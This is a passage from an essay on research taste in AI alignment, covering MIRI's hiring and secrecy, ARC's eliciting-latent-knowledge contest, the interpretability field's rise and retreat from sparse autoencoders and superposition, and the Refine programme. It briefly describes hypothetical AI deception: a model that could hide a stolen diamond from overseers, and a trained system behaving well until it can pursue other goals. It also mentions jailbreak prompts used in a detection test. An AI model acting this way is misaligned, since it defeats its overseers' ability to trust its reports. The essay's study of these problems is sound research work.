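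Workshops supplied many of the candidates. The computer scientist Buck Shlegeris handled admissions to a series of four-and-a-half-day workshops, choosing people who seemed likely to meet MIRI's technical standard. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris also mentions doing most of the technical interviews for engineers and managing grants for people to study machine learning for three months. In the summer of 2018, MIRI also took six interns and 30 summer fellows, mostly mathematical people. The workshops tested skill more than taste, but Shlegeris's judgement counted at several stages.

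MIRI's outlook also spread through contact. Soares wrote that many people find it silly at first, and that some come to accept it after months or years of it "slowly rubbing off on them". Soares hoped this was because MIRI was onto something, and not because everyone had been "tricked by false-but-compelling ideas", but people who had been tricked would feel just as convinced.

### The 2016 review

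In 2016 Open Philanthropy carried out an unusually thorough outside review of the research this taste had produced. It asked MIRI for its best recent results and received five. Its four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, reviewed the work, and it commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research mattered. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up.

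Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought that an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced about as much in one to three years, and that a supervised one would have produced considerably more. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

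Before the reviews came in, Soares had sent Open Philanthropy a set of predictions.

| Paper | Chance Soares gave of a "good" verdict from an outside reviewer | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem prover that reasons about its own proofs | 10% | Impressive |
| Assigning probabilities to logical statements | 20% | Well written, but not exciting |
| Learning to predict when answers arrive very late | 8% | Adds little, with gaps in the proof |
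| Approximating hard computations (unfinished draft) | 25% | Very mixed |

Soares was right that most reviewers would be lukewarm, but he gave poor odds to the one paper that clearly impressed them. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), that paper's outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project right away. Soares had also said that serious technical flaws would be a surprise. An outside reviewer then found several problems in the proof of another paper's main result, but suspected that considerable effort could fix them. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, posted clarifications. So outsiders could help MIRI with its mathematics even if they didn't care for its research problems.

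The advisers had tastes of their own. One wrote that the paper on logical statements didn't feel "to my aesthetic" like a deep result that would illuminate other things. This adviser preferred work such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training method's known tendency to overestimate future rewards, but thought it very possible that they had misjudged MIRI's result. A more sympathetic adviser called the theorem-prover paper a meaningful step forward, about as promising as other safety research, but doubted that the obstacle it addressed would matter in practice.

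Soares accepted many of the technical comments but thought the real disagreement was over how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. The two sides could largely agree about the papers and still disagree about whether anyone should have written them, much as the raters agreed about critiques but disagreed about conclusions. Soares said the choice of problems rested on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to pass on.

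Soares's best reply concerned two of the papers the reviewers had found dull. One gave a method that respects logical relations between claims, and the other gave a method that learns from patterns. Soares agreed that neither was compelling alone. MIRI was interested because the simplest versions of the two methods didn't fit together, and the attempt to combine them had led to logical induction. Reviewers who read the papers one at a time could hardly have predicted this, so MIRI's taste deserves some credit.

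Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering about $1.5 million a year for two years. It had strong reservations about the research, but made the grant partly because it wanted a variety of approaches in the field and partly because it didn't trust its own assessment very much. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about these subjects longest and was the most optimistic.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, largely because one machine-learning researcher, whom the field generally regarded as outstanding, had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's own advisers were still sceptical on balance.

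There is some sense in letting one enthusiast outweigh a panel. Suppose outside reviewers call a MIRI paper good 8% of the time if it is real progress and 2% of the time if it isn't. A lukewarm review then barely changes the odds of real progress, multiplying them by 0.92/0.98, or 0.94, while an enthusiastic one multiplies them by four. But a funder who consults enough people will eventually find an enthusiast. If 20 such reviewers had read the paper independently, finding at least one enthusiast would multiply the odds by only about 2.4.

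### Closing the doors

In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Soares gave several reasons. A real theory of how to build AI that people can align might also help others build dangerous AI sooner, and it is hard to predict which ideas will have that effect. Researchers who worried about this were avoiding whole areas of thought, and reported thinking more freely in private. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders also took time that MIRI preferred to spend on research.

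Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere, and would have more trouble attracting funding and judging new recruits. But funding held up well. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million in support that MIRI listed, so MIRI could keep operating by convincing very few people.

The loss of criticism was harder to make up for. MIRI warned in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that its public research was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole. An outsider who disliked the published work could therefore be missing the important part, and no outsider could check the private work as reviewers had checked the proof in 2016.

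Secrecy may have limited criticism inside MIRI too. Taylor, who also co-wrote the logical induction paper, recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that MIRI had told researchers not even to ask one another what they were working on, in case it was a secret project. Soares described a later policy that was nearly the opposite, letting colleagues share ideas first and worry about safety before publication. MIRI announced that policy after Taylor left in 2017, so the practice may have changed.

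Soares compared MIRI's early ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electricity, which became widely useful only after James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations. Soares concluded that such insights often come from small communities, and that Faraday did not need to promote his journal. But Faraday published his experiments for decades and other people could repeat them, so his example supports letting a small group work patiently more strongly than it supports keeping the group's work private.

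### From research to raising the alarm

Soares wrote in MIRI's 2020 update that its main private project had "largely failed". The project had sought an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind modern machine learning, as a foundation for AI that people could align. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus, partly because it was moving too slowly. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the project.

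Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Other researchers would want to know, because somebody else should try again if the team had carried it out badly, but not if the theory was wrong. They couldn't find out because the work was still private.

MIRI noticed the failure by itself within about four years and said so in public, which many groups never do. But its leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, and said that whatever they did next was unlikely to resemble what was popular elsewhere. They did consider having MIRI host a more diverse set of projects.

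MIRI's leaders decided that the whole alignment field was unlikely to succeed in time. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024) announced that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communications over research, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The post included a dissent from a colleague who thought research was still MIRI's greater strength and wanted more empirical staff. So people at MIRI could disagree with the leadership in public, at least about strategy.

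In June 2024 MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave to work independently. A MIRI staff member explained in the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that the leadership didn't have enough hope in this research to keep supporting it, though the research still seemed good for the world. MIRI's leaders no longer shared the taste for which they had hired these people. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, reported being out of a job for over a month without securing new funding. An organization formed to support several former staff got only small grants.

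By 2026 MIRI was mainly an advocacy and policy organization. It publishes policy memos and AI StopWatch, a daily news commentary introduced in *Announcing* (2026). Its Technical Governance Team writes the *MIRI TGT Blog*, which covers subjects such as how to verify what people use large computers for. MIRI reports in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that it has roughly tripled its reserves and can hire again.

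Other former staff moved towards experiments well before 2024. Shlegeris went to Redwood Research and helped develop AI control, and Evan Hubinger went to Anthropic and led experiments on deceptive models. MIRI's filter evidently did not fix their methods permanently. But they changed direction after leaving, which fits Kekulé's advice about escaping a school better than it fits the idea that MIRI was open to other approaches.

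### Christiano's taste and ARC's open call

Christiano also has a strong taste for theory, but has used it more publicly. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes proposing a way to train an AI system and then looking for any plausible story in which the system ends up deliberately working against people. Even an unlikely story means the proposal needs changing or replacing. This is much faster than building the system, and a critic can join in with just a good counterexample.

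ARC applied this method to a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and stick a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system might contain the information that the diamond is gone, while everyone watching the screen thinks it is safe. ARC wanted a way to train the system to report such information. This is difficult because a system that reports the truth and one that reports what people would believe may give the same answers whenever people can check them.

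In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for training strategies it could not immediately break. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. That is less than 4% of what MIRI spent in 2020, not counting ARC's staff time. Nobody solved the problem. ARC said several entries contained ideas or counterexamples it had not seen before, and that the number and quality of entries surprised it. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals were more alike than it had expected.

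ARC's small team may have already searched the area well, but the contestants had also all read ARC's long report. It explained the approaches its researchers had tried and why they failed, so many contestants probably started where ARC had stopped. The contest also asked only for answers to ARC's problem, so someone who thought ARC had chosen the wrong problem was unlikely to win a prize for saying so. Still, ARC's researchers had written down enough of their taste for strangers to use it and argue with it. MIRI found this very difficult and eventually stopped trying.

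### Did the filter protect hard problems or shut out correction?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on theories of agency, has made perhaps the best case for protecting work on hard problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), a postmortem of the field, compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth argues that newcomers who try the hard problems usually get stuck and have nothing to show for it, while those who pick easier problems publish results, get funding and train the next newcomers. The field therefore drifts toward easier problems without anyone deciding that the hard ones don't matter. Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, because they are better able to work out for themselves how to approach a hard problem.

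If Wentworth is right, a group needs some kind of filter to stay on a hard problem. MIRI's filter kept people on one for years. A MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the Agent Foundations work a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas became basic to discussions of agency. MIRI researchers also helped write the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which argued that a trained system might behave well only until it can safely pursue other goals. That idea was purely theoretical when the paper came out, but researchers now run experiments on it.

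But mathematicians who choose a problem partly because they can prove things about it may also be searching under a streetlight. In 2016 Soares found probability for mathematical facts "surprisingly tractable", and described MIRI's best results as low-hanging fruit on strange branches. Wentworth warns against easy substitutes, but his argument doesn't give a group a way to tell whether its own favourite problem is one of them.

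MIRI's critics think its researchers stopped hearing objections. Another commenter on the fundraiser quoted a review by Clara Collier, who complained that MIRI had kept the same core argument while AI changed from hand-written programs to neural networks. The employee answered that the danger never depended on the kind of AI, and that neural networks make it worse because nobody understands how they work. In 2024 a commenter on the newsletter accused MIRI of ignoring its strongest critics, and another replied that MIRI had published more dialogues with critics than almost any other organization in the field.

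The employee's answer may support the warning that advanced AI is dangerous however people build it, but it doesn't justify the research plan. The 2017 project was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, and it became less useful as deep learning improved. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers had raised a similar worry about MIRI's earlier work. MIRI started an agenda closer to mainstream machine learning that year, but largely dropped it after the people leading it left. Like Laplace's circle at Arcueil, MIRI had outside critics who were right about something important, but there was no experiment as decisive as the demonstration of Fresnel's bright spot to convince it.

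Secrecy probably did more harm than the filter. MIRI hired most strictly for taste while its researchers were publishing logical induction and the ideas behind embedded agency. It then relaxed the filter and began keeping its research secret, and the employee who praised the earlier work says that the later push produced "(essentially) nothing". This compares only two projects, and the second was more ambitious, so it might have failed even without secrecy. Still, it gives little support to the idea that close agreement on taste ruined MIRI's research.

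MIRI could do most to settle the matter by publishing its notes from the 2017 project, or by showing them to a few trusted outsiders if it still considers them dangerous. If specialists in programming languages or machine learning quickly found a basic mistake that MIRI had taken years to notice, that would be strong evidence that MIRI had cut itself off from correction. If they got stuck in the same places as MIRI, the problem was probably just hard.

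Hiring records would help too. MIRI presumably turned down some very able people because their taste didn't fit. If many of them went on to make progress on MIRI's own problems by other routes, the filter kept out many people who could have helped. If nearly all of them moved on to easier questions, that would support Wentworth's view.

The breakup of the Agent Foundations team offers another test. After eminent life scientists died, newcomers brought fresh ideas into the scientists' subfields. If MIRI's leaders had been holding agent foundations back in a similar way, the subject should have gained new people and methods since 2024. Little new work since then would be harder to interpret, because the researchers lost their salaries at the same time as their bosses.

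## Did interpretability researchers settle too early on one picture of neural networks?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a neural network computes by studying its parts. They can switch off any part and see what changes, so they have plenty of experiments they can use to check whether their taste is good, while MIRI's researchers had few.

Much of the field came to believe that neural networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that researchers had to separate these concepts before they could understand a network. Nick Cammarata, who had helped introduce this picture, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that he and his colleagues had misread their main example.

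### How Olah's taste spread

A neuron in a network combines numbers from the previous layer into one number, its activation. Chris Olah thought anyone who looked patiently enough at single neurons and their connections would find algorithms people can understand. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues argued this in *Zoom In*, an essay on the image-recognition network InceptionV1. They showed, for example, how detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars, and called such groups of connected neurons circuits.

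*Zoom In* came out in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah helped edit. After co-founding Anthropic in 2021, Olah built a team there that published on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Like Liebig with the *Annalen*, Olah's circle did not need approval from outside editors, and it could write long illustrated essays that newcomers enjoyed.

Researchers also carried this taste from one group to another. Neel Nanda worked on Olah's team, then mentored newcomers through MATS and came to lead the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Hoagy Cunningham worked at MATS in 2023 on sparse autoencoders, which became the field's favourite tool, and later joined Anthropic. People who never met these researchers could still read the essays and try Olah's exercises for training taste.

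### Three concepts in two neurons

One neuron in InceptionV1 responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) found such neurons in a small language model too, and concluded that individual neurons were not a natural unit for people to study.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. Suppose a network has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and has to keep track of three concepts. It could use these combinations:

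- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tulip: (−0.5, −0.87)

On a graph, the pairs of numbers for the cat, the car and the tulip are three arrows of equal length, 120° apart. If a picture contains more than one of these things, their arrows add up. To check for a cat, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the cat's two numbers and adds the results. It does the same for the car and the tulip, and ignores any total below zero.

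| In the picture | Activations | Cat reading | Car reading | Tulip reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A cat and a car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network gets the first two pictures right, but it can't distinguish the third, which contains all three things, from an empty one. This hardly matters if each thing appears independently in 1% of pictures, because all three then appear together in one picture in a million. If each appeared in half the pictures, the network would fail on one picture in eight. Superposition is therefore useful only for rare concepts.

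Turning all three arrows by the same angle would work equally well, but each neuron would then respond to a different mixture. If networks do this, the things that activate a neuron may have nothing in common, and a researcher who studies single neurons is mostly wasting time.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It learns a dictionary of directions *d<sub>i</sub>*, each of length 1, and describes the original network's activations *x* as a sum of a few of them:

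$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\,d_i \qquad\qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly the description uses entry *i*, and is never negative. The first part of the loss is larger when the description is less accurate, and the second is larger when the *f<sub>i</sub>* add up to more. For the picture of the cat, "1 cat" and "1.5 cat, 0.5 car and 0.5 tulip" both give exactly the right activations, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The second part of the loss is *λ* for "1 cat" and 2.5*λ* for the other description, so training favours "1 cat". Researchers call the dictionary entries features, and hope that each one corresponds to a single concept.

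### What the shared picture made possible

Anthropic had first tried changing the network itself. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarizes this 2022 work, in which a new kind of neuron raised the share of neurons whose meaning people could quickly recognize from 35% to 60%. But the change may have made other concepts even harder to find, and the team moved on to dictionaries.

Progress was then very fast. In October 2023 the team used a sparse autoencoder to extract readable features from a one-layer language model, and said the next obstacle was engineering rather than science. Seven months later it had found millions of features in Claude Sonnet, a commercial model. A reader's summary in the comments on *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* describes features that respond to the same thing in different languages and in images. The feature for the bridge was close to features for other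 San Francisco landmarks, and when Anthropic amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost everything it wrote.

Other groups could reuse the method right away. DeepMind released a large set of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata now works, described training one on Meta's Llama 3, labelling the features automatically and using them to change the model's behaviour.

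Sparse autoencoders also gave newcomers a supply of problems they could finish, as Liebig's bulbs had done for chemistry students. Anyone with a modest computing budget could try to make the descriptions a little more accurate without making them longer, and publish the improvement. A later reviewer of the 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* wrote on LessWrong that sparse autoencoders had significantly shaped the field, largely because of that paper.

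*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from early 2025, calls sparse autoencoders (SAEs) the "hot topic" of the previous year and a half, and says that few studies had rigorously compared them with simpler methods. The crowding looks like that of Kitcher's chemists, who all chose X-rays, but nobody seems to have measured whether a third of the field or most of it worked on SAEs at the peak.

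### The tool disappoints

In July 2024 the researcher Lucius Bushnaq pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's version of them usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. Leo Gao, who had built sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed, and Nanda replied that researchers did not know how to evaluate the quality of sparse autoencoders.

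Nanda's team at DeepMind then tested whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. Some of the harmful prompts used jailbreaks, and some of the harmless ones looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful question. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others with jailbreaks not used in training.

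The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each of a layer's activations. It was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one feature from the sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

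Smith and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features useful for spotting flaws in their data, such as a difference in punctuation between the harmful and harmless examples. But they stopped prioritizing work to improve sparse autoencoders, and guessed that the field had put too much effort into them.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Their sparse autoencoders kept producing promising results, which disappeared whenever the researchers compared them with a strong enough simple method. They admitted that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, which makes the finding more believable. But the finding is less independent of the DeepMind result than it looks, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan helped write both.

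Sam Marks of Anthropic thought the DeepMind test was the wrong one, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a detector handle unfamiliar prompts. Marks therefore took the results as evidence against interpretability in this setting more than against sparse autoencoders. Another commenter suggested that the model might have a concept of "schmarmful" intent, which is very close but not identical to the human concept of harmful intent. A probe trained on human labels would then be aimed at the human concept, even though predicting the model's behavior requires finding the model's own.

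One of the DeepMind researchers answered that this test was only part of the reason for the change of plan. Several other attempts had failed, and if the tool were as good as people hoped, finding a use for it should not have been so hard. That seems the stronger argument, since a single bad result is easy to explain away.

In theory, a dictionary can also describe a network's activity perfectly without containing any of the network's concepts. In the two-neuron example, a dictionary containing the arrows opposite to cat, car and tulip could still describe every picture, by calling a cat "not-car plus not-tulip". The only sign of the problem would be that its descriptions are longer than necessary, and nobody knows how long they should be in a real model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this in 2026 with artificial data whose true features the researchers had chosen. Three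 of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

### Cammarata goes back to the car

Even if sparse autoencoders are a bad tool, the theory behind them could still be right, since networks could be full of superposition that the autoencoders fail to undo. Cammarata went further and disputed that ordinary neurons are arbitrary mixtures at all.

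*Zoom In* introduced superposition with one circuit, in which a car detector connects to a set of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later layer recovers it. He says it was the only such circuit they published and the only one he ever saw, and that he knows of no examples from anyone else.

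Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret before, but now 99–100% of them were. Then he varied the network's size by a factor of 300. On the superposition theory, each neuron in a smaller network should represent more unrelated things. But in his smaller networks, one neuron covered all kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

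Cammarata thinks most neurons that look polysemantic have expanded from one idea. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it an arbitrary mixture.

For Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Earlier estimates of the share with one main job in language models were far lower.

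| Year | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Share of neurons whose meaning a person can quickly guess (Anthropic, before SoLU) | 35% |
| 2023 | Median neuron's score out of 14 for interpretability (Anthropic, one-layer model) | 0 |
| 2023 | Share of neurons interpretable on the most generous measure (OpenAI) | 1.7% |
| 2026 | Share of neuron halves with one main job (Cammarata, Qwen3-32B) | About 90% |

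The models, tools and definitions all changed between these measurements, so the table is not evidence of steady progress. Even the first two, made by the same team about a year apart, are hard to reconcile. The results depend heavily on how much of a neuron's weaker activity counts. One neuron in Qwen responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata would call that one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge might call it three. He describes the audits as preliminary and the essay as a working hypothesis, and warns against taking any single score too seriously.

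Other measurements support the same conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, nine months before the essay, reported that researchers need no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features to describe what a model is doing. Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire followed with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also found that a short written description of a neuron was enough to tell passages in which it fired from random text with 95% accuracy. But they concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

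Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, avoided part of the argument about definitions by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as at what makes it fire (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026). One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel writer John. The two topics have little obvious connection apart from the name, and the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

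They then tested neurons on practical tasks, much as DeepMind had done with sparse autoencoders. In Part 2 they report that using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had found the same weakness in sparse autoencoders, but neurons need no second network and are very easy to try.

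### Does superposition survive?

Many researchers were unmoved, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the essay interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

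Hilton's objection holds even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, because understanding every neuron is not the same as understanding the whole network. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's experiment on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model needs for every token (a word or part of a word) to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

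The theory may also be right about a different part of the network, the residual stream. This is the shared channel that all the layers of a language model read from and add their results to. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, because far more information has to fit there. Linsefors doesn't expect it in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

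Anthropic's interpretability team was still studying interference between features in August 2026. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assumed that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated features. They studied how two features that never occur together can still appear strongly connected because both pass through the same narrow channel. If Linsefors is right, this work remains useful even though its premise about neurons is mistaken.

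### A blind spot, or science working normally?

Some of this does look like a blind spot. Superposition guided much of the field for six years, but its founding example was one published circuit, and apparently nobody, including the people who found that circuit, checked whether later layers used it. The theory had other support, since researchers had shown in 2022 that small artificial networks learn superposition when concepts are rare, but that proves only that networks can do it. SoLU had also shown that a change of design could make many more neurons readable, which is close to what Cammarata found when he retrained InceptionV1.

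Researchers also overlooked simple methods. A commenter on the DeepMind post recalled finding at MATS in 2023 that the difference between two groups' average activations worked very well for classifying text and for steering a model. The result ended up as one figure in a larger paper. Sparse autoencoders were just becoming popular, and the commenter's team never compared the method with them.

However, the field corrected itself quickly once people began to test the tool. Bushnaq's warning came nine months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and DeepMind changed course within another year. Delbrück's doubts about dormant viruses, by comparison, lasted roughly a decade. Anyone could download an open model and rerun an experiment in days, which also explains how someone posting as inneratom-ai answered Goodfire's technical paper in under three weeks.

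The critics did not have to leave the field either. Subhash Kantamneni, whose study reported poor results for sparse autoencoders, is now a co-author of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's interpretability team. A group that selected strictly for shared taste would probably not have hired him. The paper introduced the method that Shone and Dunlap used to see what each neuron adds.

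Much of the challenge came from inside the original group of researchers or close to it. Cammarata had helped find the car circuit, which is partly why he could reinterpret it and partly why people listened. Arora and colleagues had published careful measurements months earlier, but the wide public argument began with an essay by a co-author of *Zoom In*. This resembles a pattern Merton described. Many founders never change their minds, so a field that waits for one to do so is depending on luck.

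Cammarata had also spent years outside Olah's team, and the MIRI researchers who changed direction had likewise left MIRI first. His new employer, Goodfire, stands to benefit from good news about interpretability. The Information reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Goodfire had built on sparse autoencoders itself, so it was also arguing against its own earlier method.

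This seems closer to normal correction than to a lasting blind spot, though researchers were too enthusiastic about one tool for perhaps two years. The hope of reading a whole network has become less central at Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

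Both sides still treat a concept as a direction, so that a larger activation in the same direction means more of the same concept. In the two-neuron example, (2, 0) would mean more cat. This shared assumption could turn out to be the more serious mistake. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describes such ideas as part of the field's "core aesthetic", which is close to a description of research taste. Hewitt found a single direction that pushed a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths, as if (1, 0) meant cat and (2, 0) meant something else. Adding two directions that each worked for one task could push the model towards a third, unrelated task.

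Going back to neurons does not avoid this problem, because Shone and Dunlap also describe a neuron as adding more or less of one fixed direction. Olah's team had already written, in a July 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, that if representations are not linear in this sense, "it's back to the drawing board". Hewitt's directions may not justify starting over, since he trained them specifically to have these effects and a model may never produce anything like them by itself. Researchers could test whether a model does by recording the directions that arise in ordinary use and checking whether making them stronger ever changes what effect they have instead of how large it is.

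## Can a training programme produce researchers with different taste?

Shlegeris, Hubinger and Cammarata all took up new approaches after leaving the groups that had shaped their taste. A training programme could try to produce independent researchers sooner by reaching newcomers before they absorb any group's taste. Adam Shimi tried this in 2022 with Refine, the incubator at Conjecture. MATS, which has trained far more people, does nearly the opposite by placing newcomers with established mentors.

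### Refine's case for variety

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argued for more varied approaches because no existing one looked likely to fully solve alignment. Shimi also thought the history of science showed that answers to hard questions usually come from many different approaches that each uncover some of the evidence, and rarely from one genius.

Nearly every programme for conceptual researchers relied on mentoring by people already in the field. Newcomers therefore took in their mentors' basic assumptions while still learning what the problem was, and Shimi thought this made it hard for them to explore a very different approach later. People who started alone got almost no feedback. Many also believed, wrongly in Shimi's view, that they first had to master mathematics and philosophy or read everything written about alignment.

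Refine paid five people to develop their own ideas from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. They spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and different accounts of the alignment problem. For the next ten weeks, each participant proposed an idea, discussed its assumptions and failings with Shimi, and then either developed it further or wrote it up and started another. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor, someone who tries to see the value and the faults in almost any approach instead of supervising work on a favourite topic. Five established researchers, including Wentworth and Hubinger, agreed to assess some of the results.

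The participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Paul Bricman and Linda Linsefors. None of them was British or American. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Linsefors later argued against superposition in neurons.

### Why Shimi scored it 0 out of 5

Refine aimed to produce researchers with their own agendas, radically different from established approaches. A few weeks after it ended, Shimi reported in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that none of the five participants had met that goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different. One was still building an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and one wanted more skills before working on alignment directly.

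Shimi blamed the pool of applicants first. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that include many alignment researchers. The applicants were therefore alike in many ways, and Refine was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. Although the participants came from several countries, they had probably been reading much the same things.

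The selection was also too weak. Shimi concluded that people who are to work independently right after such a programme need four traits:

- wanting to start on conceptual alignment as soon as possible
- tolerating the emotional and material hardship of independent research
- generating their own ideas
- making mistakes and learning from them

Most participants did well on these overall, but every one of them needed to improve on at least one.

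Shimi's last criticism was of the teaching. Much of the discussion had been about two of Shimi's own ideas, one on optimization and one on how to judge research methods. Shimi now thought participants should have started with an overview of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in it, so that they understood the problem in detail before proposing anything.

This remedy is hard to combine with Refine's original aim. Shimi had kept the teaching light so that participants would not inherit the field's assumptions, and a thorough tour of existing work would probably pass them on. A generalist mentor also has taste, and all five participants had the same mentor, who decided with them which ideas to drop. Refine may therefore have given them a more uniform outlook than five specialist mentors would have.

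The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, met many researchers and became more productive. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though some participants had been working on it before they came. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

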